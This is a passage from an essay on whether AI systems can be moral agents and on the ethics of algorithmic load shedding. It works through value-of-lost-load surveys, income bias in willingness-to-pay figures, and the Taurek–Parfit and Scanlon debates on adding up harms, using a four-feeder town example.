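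The optimiser probably isn't an agent by this test, though. It takes in readings, sends out orders and works through candidate plans by itself, but its rules stay the same however many shortages it handles. The learned model is harder to classify, as Floridi and Sanders illustrate with Menace, a device made of matchboxes and beads that learns noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position and each bead for a possible move. The operator removes the beads for moves that led to a loss and adds beads for moves that led to a win. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees the play improve, so Menace is an agent at that level of observation. It isn't one at the level of someone who can also see into the boxes, because the procedure for adding and removing beads is fixed.

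If a utility retrained its load-shedding model every month, a resident who saw only which streets lost power might likewise see an adapting system, while an engineer with the code would see a fixed procedure. A vendor could then make its product a moral agent by keeping the code secret, which can't be right. Floridi and Sanders would answer that people can compare levels of abstraction and that some suit a given purpose better than others. But after a blackout the purpose is usually to find out who should have done something differently, and that requires a level that includes the engineers and their code.

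They accept that praising or blaming software would be ridiculous, so they separate responsibility, which requires the right intentions, from what they call accountability, which requires only being the source of the good or evil. ("Accountability" more often means a duty to justify oneself to someone.) A search-and-rescue dog does good without being responsible for it, since for the dog the search is a game. When an artificial agent does harm, people should modify, disconnect or delete it.

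Véliz, whose own account appears below, objects that identifying a moral agent already means identifying someone whom we can evaluate as responsible. This dispute is partly about what "moral agent" means. Still, engineers trace a blackout to a cracked insulator without calling the insulator a moral agent, and it's unclear what they would gain by using the term for software. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply, argues against the method's inventors by using the same levels of abstraction to highlight how computers differ from human moral agents.

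### Johnson: the landmine and its makers

Johnson (2006) argues in *Computer systems* that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents on their own. On the traditional account Johnson uses, an action has five elements: the agent has an internal mental state, which includes an "intending to act"; the agent's body moves; the internal state causes the movement; the movement has an outward effect; and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. A computer can supply every element except the mental state. For example, when the optimiser cuts Flats, its internal calculation causes a signal, the signal opens a switch, and people lose their heating.

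Johnson argues that an intending to act comes from freedom. For example, John and Jack may have identical beliefs and desires about Mary, and each may have a gun within reach, yet only John forms the intention to shoot and does so. Johnson admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. Some computer systems also behave nondeterministically, but Johnson says we have no way of knowing whether this resembles human freedom in the respect that matters for morality. That is a good reason to doubt whether computers can be moral agents, but a poor reason to conclude, as Johnson does, that they never can be, because we also can't be sure that the two differ in that respect.

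Johnson's other argument doesn't depend on freedom. Suppose a landmine kills a child many years after a battle. Neither its designers nor the soldiers who laid it intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson concludes that designer, artefact and user acted together. An under-frequency relay is meant to protect, but its structure is similar because people set it and leave it to act years later on whoever lives along the feeder.

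According to Johnson, a program's ability to learn makes no difference to this. If the designer and user can't foresee what a program will do, they have taken a risk by releasing it. The best reply is that modern software passes through so many teams, suppliers and updates that an investigator may find no particular person behind a given behaviour. That makes it hard to assign blame, but it doesn't show that the program is an agent, just as losing the records of who laid a minefield wouldn't show that the mines are agents.

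### The case for requiring consciousness

Unlike these two accounts, Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* makes consciousness the test. For Himma, a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles such as the one against causing harm, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly to standard cases. Himma finds it reasonable to think that all of this presupposes consciousness. It also seems irrational to praise or punish a thing that can't feel pride or shame.

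The point about praise is weaker than it looks. If praise is meant to make the recipient feel good, praising something that feels nothing may be pointless, but as Semler replies, it could still deserve the praise.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives a fuller argument. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Véliz uses the idea to ask whether a being could be a moral agent without sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

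1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, a being must value something.
3. A being that can't feel can't value anything.
4. Algorithms can't feel.
5. So algorithms aren't moral agents.

A person might help a woman carry her heavy shopping because they know what aching arms feel like. For a robot that offers the same help, Véliz says, the woman's difficulty is only an instruction, not a reason. The "values" of such a machine are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number for the weight of each. This literally describes the optimiser's wᵢ. Véliz also points out that an algorithm can't assess its own objective. Software that finds poor and vulnerable people for low-quality colleges to recruit can't wonder whether this is wrong, and it can't quit.

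Véliz concedes that nobody can prove premise 4, but places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms are sentient. Premise 3 is more contested.

### Semler's reply

Semler argues that each capacity could exist without phenomenal consciousness, meaning without any felt experience. Semler claims only that this is possible, and doesn't think that simple chatbots qualify.

Action is the easiest capacity to separate from feeling. Drivers brake without being aware of every press of the pedal. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard usually doesn't either. If beliefs and desires can exist without feelings, so can the actions that result from them.

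Pain is the hard case for moral concepts, because a being that had never felt it would lack part of the concept. But the being could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough to know one's obligations. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He compares such a being to a blind person with a device that identifies colours by their light frequencies, and says this person could never grasp how colours connect with moods. Semler answers that the blind person could still learn that blue calms people, and even why it does.

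Feelings help people respond to reasons by making them notice that something is morally important. But feelings can also mislead, and people are sometimes right to decide against a strong feeling. Semler infers that feeling is one of several ways to pick up moral information.

The two sides disagree most about moral understanding. Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the explanation, and do the same for a similar case. The list does not include feeling. One objection is that psychopaths are good at working out what others feel but poor at sharing it, which might suggest that moral agency requires shared feeling. Semler replies that psychopaths may be bad moral agents, or may fall short of moral agency because of other problems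 with self-control.

Véliz claims that people need some experience of pain that they can extend to other cases, though they needn't have felt every kind. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler thinks this extension helps less than it seems to, because ordinary sadness doesn't teach a person what depression is like, and we can know that it's wrong to hurt an octopus without any idea of what being an octopus is like.

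However, all the people in these examples have felt something, so the examples can't show that a being with no feelings would understand. Semler admits that the claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and aims only to shift the burden of proof. That seems about right, since the examples make it plausible that a being could use moral knowledge without feeling, but don't show how anyone would have acquired that knowledge if nobody had ever felt pain. This gap may matter little in an actual shortage, because an operator who has never needed a ventilator also relies on what other people report.

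Véliz also worries that if we call algorithms moral agents, the people who build and use them will escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful with the term, but it does not affect whether a given machine is a moral agent. Nor would these people necessarily escape blame, since a manager and an employee can both be to blame for the same act.

### Acting for the right reasons

Suppose an operator keeps the Hospital feeder on because her car is charging in the hospital's car park. Her action is right, but she deserves no moral credit for it. Véliz quotes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's explanation that a person earns praise only if the reasons she acts on are the ones that make the action right.

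Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that machines can't act for the right reasons. If so, even a machine with a perfect record would resemble the operator with the car. According to Semler, they hold that morality can't be reduced to a code, so nobody can program moral deliberation, and they also suggest that moral judgement plausibly has a felt quality.

Semler replies that if codes are the problem, the cause is how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. A machine might deliberate without a rulebook. Language models already work without a written list of moral rules, so this possibility is no longer remote. Véliz would say that they still pursue proxies for morality. A program told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and if a programmer added an exception for vaccines, another unlisted case would arise. A trained model can handle many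 unlisted exceptions, but its trainers rewarded answers that people approved of, which is also a proxy.

The argument from right reasons is strongest against a machine that has no beliefs or desires. Semler's example of acting for a moral reason is an agent that believes helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps. A machine with such beliefs and desires could act for the right reason, unless having them requires feeling. So the argument depends on whether machines have mental states.

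### Companies as a comparison

Many philosophers already accept one kind of moral agent that has no consciousness of its own, the company. A company can hold a position that most of its members reject. Suppose a utility's three directors agree to cut Flats only if the shortage is real and Flats is the least harmful choice, and vote on each point separately:

| Director | Is the shortage real? | Is Flats the least harmful choice? | Should we cut Flats? |
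|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the votes on the two points bind the board, the company cuts Flats even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Defenders of group agency use cases like this to argue that a company's judgements aren't just the sum of its members' judgements. If a company can be a moral agent without feeling anything, perhaps a machine can too.

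But a company contains conscious people, as Semler points out, so someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness can say that the members supply it. Semler's argument therefore doesn't rely on the comparison with companies. A load-shedding optimiser is more like a board's voting rule than like the company. Both turn people's inputs into a result that perhaps none of them wanted, and nobody thinks a voting rule is a moral agent.

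### Whether current AI systems act at all

In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) accepts that a machine could in principle be a moral agent but denies that existing machines are even agents. Semler tests language models and systems that learn by trial and error from rewards against two theories of mental states. On the interpretivist theory, which builds on Dennett's intentional stance, a being has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it has them helps to explain what it does. Merely being able to describe something this way isn't enough, since people will also say that a triangle on a screen is running away from some circles. On the representationalist theory, mental states are internal representations. Semler concludes that neither theory supports attributing mental states to the systems of the time, whose leading examples were models such as GPT-4.

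Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, reach a similar verdict by comparing AI with bacteria. A bacterium moves towards nutrients and away from poisons to survive, so it has a goal of its own. Current AI systems, they argue, pursue objectives that designers fixed in advance, don't adapt to new contexts, and can't critically revise their values. The claim that they don't adapt already looks dated for agents that run a calculation, read the result and change their plan. Whether a system's goals are its own is also a doubtful test, because people get many of their values from their upbringing. Véliz answers that feelings help people change course, as when someone with a religious education becomes dissatisfied with it. Formosa et al. rely on critical reflection instead, and don't rule out a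 limited moral agency in future machines that lack consciousness.

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) asks when an AI system would have an ethics of its own rather than one its engineers imposed. Lu requires the system to derive its own moral principles, to aim at what is right because of those principles, and to revise them when they conflict. These conditions are functional, so they don't include consciousness, and Lu leaves open whether full moral responsibility would need it.

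Lu denies that current language models meet these conditions, partly because the models produce moral judgements by predicting the next token (a word or part of one). But Lu also credits AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, with insight into the game, even though it picks whichever move it calculates is most likely to win. If that way of choosing moves doesn't rule out insight, predicting tokens shouldn't by itself rule out moral reasoning. A more informative test would be whether a model works out principles that nobody gave it and keeps to them when the cases change.

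### The grid optimiser under each condition

We can predict the behaviour of the version of the optimiser that minimises expected deaths better from its formula than by supposing that it wants to save lives. Someone who wanted to save lives would try to find out about changes such as the new care home on Flats, and the optimiser never will. The case that it acts in the full sense is therefore weak, even though it selects among plans.

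A utility-maximising control system has no moral concepts, since it would work the same way whether its figures represented spoiled cheeses or deaths. It responds to moral reasons only in the weak sense that new figures change its choice. It also lacks moral understanding, because it has none of the abilities that Hills says such understanding requires. Correcting its weights would achieve anything that blaming it could.

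None of these failures is due to a lack of consciousness. Even if the program somehow began to feel pain, it would still not understand that one of its columns was about people dying.

### A language-model agent under each condition

Suppose the utility adds a language-model agent that reads messages, talks to operators, runs the optimiser and proposes plans. When asked why Hospital should stay on, the agent explains that patients on ventilators could die within minutes and that staff can't move them in time.

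An agent that carries out long tasks has a better claim to be acting than the optimiser does. If it contacts the hospital before proposing a power cut, the most useful explanation may be that it believes the backup generator is faulty and wants to make sure. The usefulness of that explanation counts as evidence of mental states on the interpretivist theory, while the representationalist theory requires evidence from inside the model. Semler's negative verdict on earlier systems doesn't settle the question for this kind of agent.

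The agent also seems to have moral concepts, at least in the sense that it can use them. Semler mentions a stricter requirement, that a being that can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary" should also be able to think "dogs are scary" and "cats are cute". Similarly, an agent that can consider cutting Hospital to spare Offices should be able to consider cutting Offices to spare Hospital. Language models usually handle such swaps easily.

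Whether a control system responds to moral reasons depends on how engineers have connected it, since the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its plan. The utility company can test this by changing the facts it gives the system. The plan should change if the hospital moved all its patients out yesterday, but not if the hospital only changed its name.

The agent could display all of Hills's abilities in conversation. If it did so reliably, including on questions unlike those in its training, Semler would have little reason to deny that it understands why cutting Hospital is wrong. Véliz would still deny it unless the agent could feel, so in this case the verdict does depend on consciousness.

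It is less clear whether the agent is fit to be held responsible. It can answer questions about its plan, but it has no money to compensate a family, and if it feels nothing, it can't suffer a punishment. Semler's thesis separates agents whose acts can be morally wrong from those that can also bear responsibility, so a machine might one day belong to the first group and not the second. Residents may treat the agent as responsible anyway because it talks like a person. Coeckelbergh (2009) discusses the moral significance of such appearances in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*.

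The rival accounts give these verdicts on the two systems:

| Account | Is the optimiser a moral agent? | Is the language-model agent one? | Would consciousness change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | No, while its rules stay fixed | Yes, at a level where it visibly adapts | No |
| Johnson | No | No | Not without freedom as well |
| Himma | No | Not unless it is conscious | Possibly for the agent, but not for the optimiser |
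| Véliz | No | Not unless it can feel | Possibly for the agent, but not for the optimiser |
| Semler | No | Only if it has all the capacities, which nobody has shown | No |

Asking the agent whether it feels anything wouldn't help much, because it learned to talk from people who have feelings and often describe them. The utility can test whether a moral consideration changes the agent's plan, but it has no comparably simple test for sentience. On Himma's and Véliz's accounts, the agent's status as a moral agent may therefore stay unknown even after it has passed every behavioural test.

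## What the "utility" in a control system measures

Engineers often use "utility" to mean the number that an optimiser maximises. In load shedding they usually minimise a loss instead, which is equivalent to maximising its negative. Economists and moral philosophers use the word for other things, and a claim that is true of one kind of utility can be false of another.

### Three meanings of one word

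In decision theory, utility is a number that represents the preferences of a consistent chooser. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, we can give every outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. These conditions include that the preferences don't run in a circle, and that a preference for one gamble over another doesn't change when the same chance of a third outcome is added to both. The numbers only summarise the preferences, and their scale is arbitrary. If 0 and 1 represent a resident's preference between a dark evening and a lit one, 0 and 100 do it equally well. Adding one resident's numbers to another's is therefore meaningless until someone chooses a common scale.

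Moral philosophers usually use "utility" to mean well-being, or how well a person's life goes for that person. Jeremy Bentham identified it with pleasure and the absence of pain, while others include health or friendship. People sometimes prefer what is worse for them, especially when they are misinformed. According to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Values of customer reliability* (2024), households with solar panels would pay less to avoid power cuts than households without panels. The regulator suggests that some owners may not know that many solar systems stop working when the grid does. Those owners' answers reflect their preferences but understate how bad an outage would be for them.

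In engineering, utility can be any quantity that a program can compute. A program designed to maximise the number of dark streets would therefore be a utility maximiser, and it would be good at its task if it found the maximum.

An argument can slide from one meaning to another without anyone noticing:

1. The optimiser picks the plan with the highest utility.
2. The plan with the highest utility does the most good for the people affected.
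3. So the optimiser picks the plan that does the most good.

The first premise is true if utility means the objective value, and the second if it means total well-being. Both are true together only if the objective value tracks well-being, which is the point in question. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute comes close to confusing the two meanings. It calls consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences, inherently algorithmic, and holds that machines could compute utility more reliably than people can. An optimiser does add more reliably than a person, but its total will still be wrong if the figures it adds don't track well-being.

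Being rational doesn't require a grid company to minimise the total money its customers lose. Another version of the argument is that it does, because consistent choosers act as if they maximise expected utility. But a company that ranked plans by expected deaths would be just as consistent.

### How economists estimate the value of lost load

Money often enters the objective function through the value of lost load. There is no separate market in which people buy reliability, so economists have to estimate what it is worth. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), which the consulting firm wrote for the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes four methods:

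- Stated preference: researchers ask customers what they would pay to avoid an imagined outage.
- Revealed preference: researchers look at what customers actually spend on protection such as backup generators.
- Lost output: economists divide the value of what people produce with electricity by the amount of electricity they use. If a town's workshops turn out $5 million of goods with 1,000 MWh, each lost megawatt-hour costs $5,000.
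- Direct cost: customers report what past outages cost them.

Brattle used surveys in Texas. Households imagined that a company offered instant backup power during one particular outage for a single fee. Those who accepted a low fee then saw a higher one, and those who refused a high fee saw a lower one. From the answers of 2,975 households, a statistical model estimated the average amount people would pay for outages of different lengths. Businesses instead estimated their total costs directly. The researchers then divided each loss by the electricity that the customer would have used. For a four-hour outage, the results were:

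| Customers | Loss per outage | Average use | Value per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | $14 | 1.8 kW | $2,039 |
| Small businesses | $1,928 | 1.9 kW | $253,454 |
| Medium and large businesses | $10,524 | 326.3 kW | $8,064 |

A small business uses about as much electricity as a home, yet each megawatt-hour it loses counts for 124 times as much. Part of this gap may come from the questions, since households said what they would pay to avoid an outage and businesses said what they would lose in one. An optimiser given these weights would cut power to a hundred homes before cutting it to one small business that uses as much electricity as one of those homes.

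The average depends heavily on which customers it includes. Brattle put the average across all customers at $35,685 per MWh for a one-hour outage, with a 95% confidence interval from about $25,000 to $53,000. It rises to $61,394 without the large users that connect directly to transmission lines, whom Texas utilities rarely disconnect. Brattle's *Estimating the Value of Electricity Reliability* reports that the state's regulator adopted the estimates for its work on market design, which is a different purpose from choosing whom to disconnect. An average may be good enough for a planner deciding whether another power station is worth its cost.

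Australian figures reverse the Texas ranking. The Australian Energy Regulator surveyed 3,600 households and 2,323 businesses in 2024 and valued a lost kilowatt-hour at A$41.48 for homes, A$34.39 for commercial users, A$33.49 for industry and A$22.25 for farms. Its survey five years earlier used nearly the same method but put homes last at A$24.08 and industry first at A$63.79. The regulator found that households had become willing to pay more and businesses less, but warned that changes in the mix of businesses surveyed may have shifted the results. Between surveys, the Australian Energy Regulator (2025) only adjusts the values for inflation, by 3.81% in December 2025, so a change in ranking could go unnoticed for years.

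The Australian advocacy group PIAC objected in its *Submission to AER Values of Customer Reliability Methodology Draft Determination* (2024) that a very short survey makes the public weigh trade-offs that even energy professionals couldn't manage. The regulator considers its method rigorous and values the direct contact with customers. Both may be right, since a rigorous survey can still include questions that people have no good way to answer.

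### Why richer users count for more

What someone will pay to avoid a harm depends on how bad the harm is and on how much the money matters to them. For small sums, roughly:

willingness to pay = well-being lost ÷ well-being from one extra dollar

Suppose a power cut would reduce the well-being of each of two households by 12 units. The poorer household would pay $12 to stay connected, because an extra dollar is worth one unit to it. The richer household would pay $48, because an extra dollar is worth only a quarter of a unit to it. A program that minimises losses in dollars would cut off the poorer household. It would do so even if the poorer household would suffer three times as much, because that household would still pay only $36.

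In its survey, the Australian Energy Regulator found that people who said they lived comfortably would pay more for reliability than people who couldn't meet basic expenses. The regulator took this as evidence that the survey worked, which is fair if the aim is to measure willingness to pay. Brattle's review of earlier research notes that low answers may reflect a low ability to pay. In Texas, Brattle used census data to weight the average so that households above and below the median income counted in proportion to their numbers. This corrects for differences in who replied, but doesn't adjust for what they could afford.

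Values also differ by place. The Australian Energy Regulator's *2025 Residential VCR segments ($/kWh)* (2025) lists household values from A$25.81 per kilowatt-hour in one regional zone to A$57.20 in the cities and suburbs of another. The zones are based on climate and remoteness, so income may not explain the gap. But an optimiser using these weights would cut two kilowatt-hours of supply to homes in the first zone to avoid cutting one in the second.

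The best defence of willingness to pay is that customers fund the grid through their bills. A regulator who made poor households pay for more reliability than they wanted would not be helping them. In a shortage, however, nobody is buying anything. The household that stays connected doesn't pay the one that loses power, so the program uses the richer household's $48 in its calculation, but nobody pays it.

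Researchers can instead ask how much compensation people would accept for an outage. Income doesn't limit that amount, but someone short of money may still accept less. A simpler remedy is to give every household the same value per megawatt-hour, or to multiply poorer households' figures by a factor that offsets the difference in income. Either change probably makes the figure a better measure of how much people would suffer, though it less accurately reflects what they would pay.

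### What the figures leave out

Long outages are the clearest omission. The published Australian values cover outages of up to 12 hours and exclude widespread ones. Brattle advises against using its estimates for one-day and three-day outages directly in disaster planning. The standard British figure is based on outages of up to four hours, according to Economic Insight's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long-duration supply interruptions* (2025). The consultancy wrote it for a network company in north-west England after Storm Arwen, which left nearly 4,000 British customers without power for over a week in 2021.

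Economic Insight starts from the value of lost load, £167 a day for an average household, and adds the harms that this figure misses, including spoiled food, lost working time, and the loss of heating, light and hot meals. A separate calculation covers closed supermarkets and pharmacies. This method puts the cost of a five-day outage for a very vulnerable household with an electric car at £2,304, compared with £835 using the value of lost load alone. The method adds only £5 a day for the risk to a vulnerable person's health from losing heating, but £35 a day, after the first day, for being unable to use an electric car.

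Measuring value per megawatt-hour can also understate how much people need electricity in cold weather. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* puts the new British average at £23,271 per MWh, almost the same as the older figure. Customers cared more about avoiding a cut in winter than in summer, yet the winter value per megawatt-hour was lower because people use more electricity in winter. In an invented example, a household might value avoiding a summer cut at £10 and a winter cut at £12. If it would have used 0.4 kWh during the summer cut and 0.6 kWh during the winter one, those values work out at £25,000 per MWh in summer and £20,000 in winter. NERA asks whether it is time to stop quoting the value per megawatt-hour. An optimiser using this measure to choose which homes to cut on a single evening could make the same mistake, giving homes with electric heating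 a lower value because they use more electricity.

The method suits medical dependence worst. In Texas, households with health needs that require power would pay more than others to avoid a short outage, but the difference disappeared for longer outages. The danger to someone on a breathing machine grows as its battery runs down, so these answers can't reflect that danger. The Australian regulator capped household answers at A$32 a month, roughly the cost of a backup system for a one-hour outage, so a person whose life depended on the supply could count for no more than someone who would pay that much to keep the television on.

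Hospitals also rank low if the figure covers only their own costs, which don't include the harm to a patient who dies. In Brattle's public safety category, which includes hospitals, police stations and fire stations, customers reported an average loss of $3,680 per outage. Industrial sites where a power cut would be dangerous reported $23,509. If a utility ranked critical loads by these figures, it would protect a refinery before a hospital.

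### Four objectives for the same town

In the four-feeder town, the value of lost load is only one of the things the utility could minimise. If it keeps a single feeder off for all four hours, the choices compare as follows:

| Feeder cut | Energy not supplied | Money lost | Households cut off | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 40 MWh | $360,000 | 2,000 | 0.008 |
| Flats | 40 MWh | $120,000 | 5,000 | 0.024 |
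| Offices | 40 MWh | $600,000 | 3,000 | 0.004 |
| Hospital | 40 MWh | $1,600,000 | 1,000 | 0.200 |

Minimising the energy not supplied sounds the most neutral, but here it gives a four-way tie at 40 MWh. The program still has to return something, and might return whichever feeder comes first in its data file. Hill could then lose power in every such shortage because of the order in which someone typed the names. (Rotation would avoid this, and is a matter of fairness.)

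As before, a system that minimises money lost cuts Flats, and one that minimises expected deaths cuts Offices. A system that minimises the number of households cut off chooses Hospital, which has the fewest homes on its line, and this causes 50 times as many expected deaths as cutting Offices. If a constraint protects Hospital, the same system cuts Hill.

The money result also depends on which survey the utility company uses. Suppose the company keeps the same formula but replaces the invented values with official ones, treating Flats as all homes and Offices as all commercial users. On the Texas four-hour values for homes and for medium and large businesses, cutting Flats costs $81,560 and cutting Offices costs $322,560, so the program cuts Flats rather than Offices. On the Australian values from 2024, cutting Flats costs about A$1.66 million and cutting Offices about A$1.38 million, so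 it cuts Offices instead.

People made almost all the contestable choices before the program ran. Whoever chose to count households decided that people at work in offices don't count and that a ward full of patients adds nothing to the count of homes nearby. Using money as the measure meant accepting the survey's valuation of a poor household's evening. The program only had to find the plan with the smallest total. Robu, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *Consider ethical and social challenges in smart grid research*, likewise argue that the ethical choices in software for deciding who gets energy first lie in how people design and program it.

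### The argument that no formula is enough

Each of these objectives misses something, and an engineer's natural response is to add more terms. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that this could never be enough. They are writing about autonomous weapons, but the reasoning extends to other life-and-death choices:

1. No set of rules captures morality so fully that someone without moral judgement could apply it correctly in every case.
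2. A program can only apply rules.
3. So a program will sometimes make moral mistakes, even with perfect information.

They support the first premise by showing how much the main moral theories leave to judgement. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought human affairs were too complicated for rules of conduct to hold without exceptions. W. D. Ross thought we have several basic duties, and that when they conflict we can only study the situation and form an opinion about which matters most. Even philosophers who define right action by rules accept that seeing whether a rule applies can take sensitivity and imagination.

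Better data would fix some of the grid optimiser's failures, such as a figure for Flats that ignores the new care home, but not all of them. Suppose the power company promised Flats last week that another district would lose power first in the next shortage. No one can measure how many expected deaths keeping that promise is worth. An engineer could add a term for promises but would have to judge how large to make it, and the next shortage might raise another consideration that nobody had listed.

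One reply is that the town needs only a tolerable rule for choosing between feeders, not a formula for the whole of morality. People already accept such rules in tax codes and hospital triage, knowing that they sometimes give bad results. The argument shows that a formula will go wrong somewhere, but not that it will do so more often than a tired operator with ten minutes to decide. Purves and colleagues treat their objection as a strong reason against using such machines, but one that other reasons can outweigh, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than people.

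The second premise has also weakened since 2015. Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025), in *Organising AI for safety*, point out that the designers of learning controllers for small local grids don't fix in advance what the controller will do with each input. This supports Semler's reply that a machine might deliberate without a rulebook. A defender of the argument can answer that a trained network is still a formula, only a very long one that no one can read. But if such a network ever judged as well as a wise person, the defender would have to accept that morality fits in a formula after all. Gazos and colleagues also raise the more practical doubt that training data limit what a controller can do, while human operators can improvise. That contrast is less sharp for language-model agents, but it applies fully to the learned load-shedding model, which has only a few local readings to work from.

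Much of the unease about formulas concerns weighted sums, in which enough spoiled food will eventually outweigh a life. But a formula can also contain constraints, like the one that keeps Hospital on, or a strict order of priority that minimises deaths first and uses money only to break ties. Someone who thinks certain things may never be traded can therefore express that belief in a formula too.

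Constraints still need judgement. The engineer has to decide whether "hospital" includes a dialysis clinic, or a house with a ventilator in the bedroom. A rule against any risk of death would forbid every option in the town, so someone has to set a limit. If the program otherwise minimises financial cost, it cuts Hill when the limit is 0.01 expected deaths and Offices when the limit is 0.007. At 0.003 no plan is allowed, even with rotation, and a person has to decide which rule to break.

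## Whether harm to different people may be added up

Suppose the town's utility had perfect figures for what an outage would do to every resident. It would still need a reason to add those figures together. A program that minimises harm relies on roughly this argument:

1. A single scale can measure what each person stands to lose.
2. The losses of different people add up, and the total shows how bad an outcome is.
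3. It makes no moral difference how a loss comes about, for instance whether someone causes it or fails to prevent it.
4. So the system should choose the plan with the smallest total.

The problems with surveys and prices concern the first premise. Philosophers have debated the second and third premises for more than fifty years, mostly using examples involving drugs, boats and runaway trolleys.

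### Taurek's challenge

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) rejected the second premise. He imagined having a supply of a drug that six dying people need. One of them, David, needs all of it, and each of the others needs only a fifth. Most people would save the five. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would flip a coin to give each of them an even chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between saving fifty people and saving one.

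One of Taurek's arguments starts from David's point of view. If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anybody. Someone might object that five deaths are worse than one, but David could ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is the worse outcome for him, and none of the five would lose more than he would. Taurek then argues that anyone else may do for David what David may do for himself. An outsider therefore has no duty to save the five unless they have some special obligation, such as a promise.

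Taurek also argues that separate losses don't combine into a larger one. If many people each have a mild headache, none of them has a migraine. If six equally valuable objects were in a fire, he would save the five in one room rather than the one in another, because together they would be worth more to him. But he thinks a person's loss matters because of what it means to that person, and it means no more to them if four others die too. On this view, the town's optimiser treats residents like objects when it adds their losses together.

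### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that people are permitted to favour themselves, but that this permission doesn't extend to bystanders. Suppose we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, without losing anything ourselves. Perhaps the second stranger may save their own arm and let the first die. It doesn't follow that we may do the same. Taurek thinks it does, and Parfit could think of nobody else who held that view. A utility choosing between feeders is in the bystander's position, because it doesn't risk injury itself.

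Fifty headaches in one person's life are more suffering than one, even though they never become a migraine. Taurek doesn't object to that kind of sum, and it is hard to see why it should stop making sense when fifty people have one headache each. If suffering added up only when one person felt all of it, we might as well require that they feel it all at one moment, in which case a year of pain would be no worse than its worst second.

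Taurek thought that equal chances best express equal concern. Parfit answered, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He granted that tossing a coin has some merit, but thought the extra lives outweigh it. This seems right when the losses are equal. In the drug case, tossing a coin saves three people on average, while dividing the drug saves five, and two more deaths are a lot to accept for the sake of equal chances.

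### A million dark homes and one ventilator

Power shortages often harm some people far more than others. Suppose a fault means a grid operator must either black out a million homes for an hour or cut one small feeder, which will kill a person on a ventilator. An optimiser that assigns a cost of $10 million to a death and $12 to each home's hour without power will calculate that the blackout costs $12 million, so it will cut the feeder and let the person die. If the blackout affected 800,000 homes, it would cost $9.6 million, and the optimiser would black out the homes and save the person.

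Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes a similar example from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in a television station's transmitter room. He is getting extremely painful shocks, and nobody can free him without taking a World Cup match off the air for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram doubts, perhaps half in jest, that most people would agree.

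*On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) examines Scanlon's general rule that the number of people who would suffer a smaller harm matters only when that harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one. Enough cases of paralysis might outweigh a death, but no number of mild headaches could. Frances Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities likewise excludes losses that are too small compared with what someone else has at stake. One of her reasons is that a healthy person has a duty to put up with something like a sore throat to save a life. If each of the million residents has a duty to sit in the dark for an hour to keep a stranger alive, their number doesn't remove that duty.

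Parfit's alternative explanation is that we favour the person who would end up worst off. He asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind rather than save any number of blind people from arthritis. Blindness is the larger loss, but whoever we fail to help will have both conditions. Someone who hesitates here probably cares about who ends up worst off, not only about the size of the loss.

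Kamm also applies her principle to ties. If we can either save one person's life, or save another's and also cure a sore throat, she thinks the sore throat shouldn't decide whom we save. Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, defend this on grounds of fairness, since the first person would lose a 50% chance of living for the sake of a sore throat. An optimiser does let such small harms break ties. If two feeders each supplied one patient on a ventilator and only one feeder could stay on, one extra freezer of food would decide which patient lived.

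Scanlon's rule is hard to apply to real feeders, because each serves people with very different needs. Tomlin shows that the result then depends on which loss we compare the small ones with. In a case adapted from his, a utility can keep only one of two feeders on. Without power, 100 people on North would each suffer a mild impairment, and 10 people on South would each suffer a severe one. Assume that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one, and that ten severe ones outweigh a death, but that a mild impairment is too small to count against a death. The utility should keep North on.

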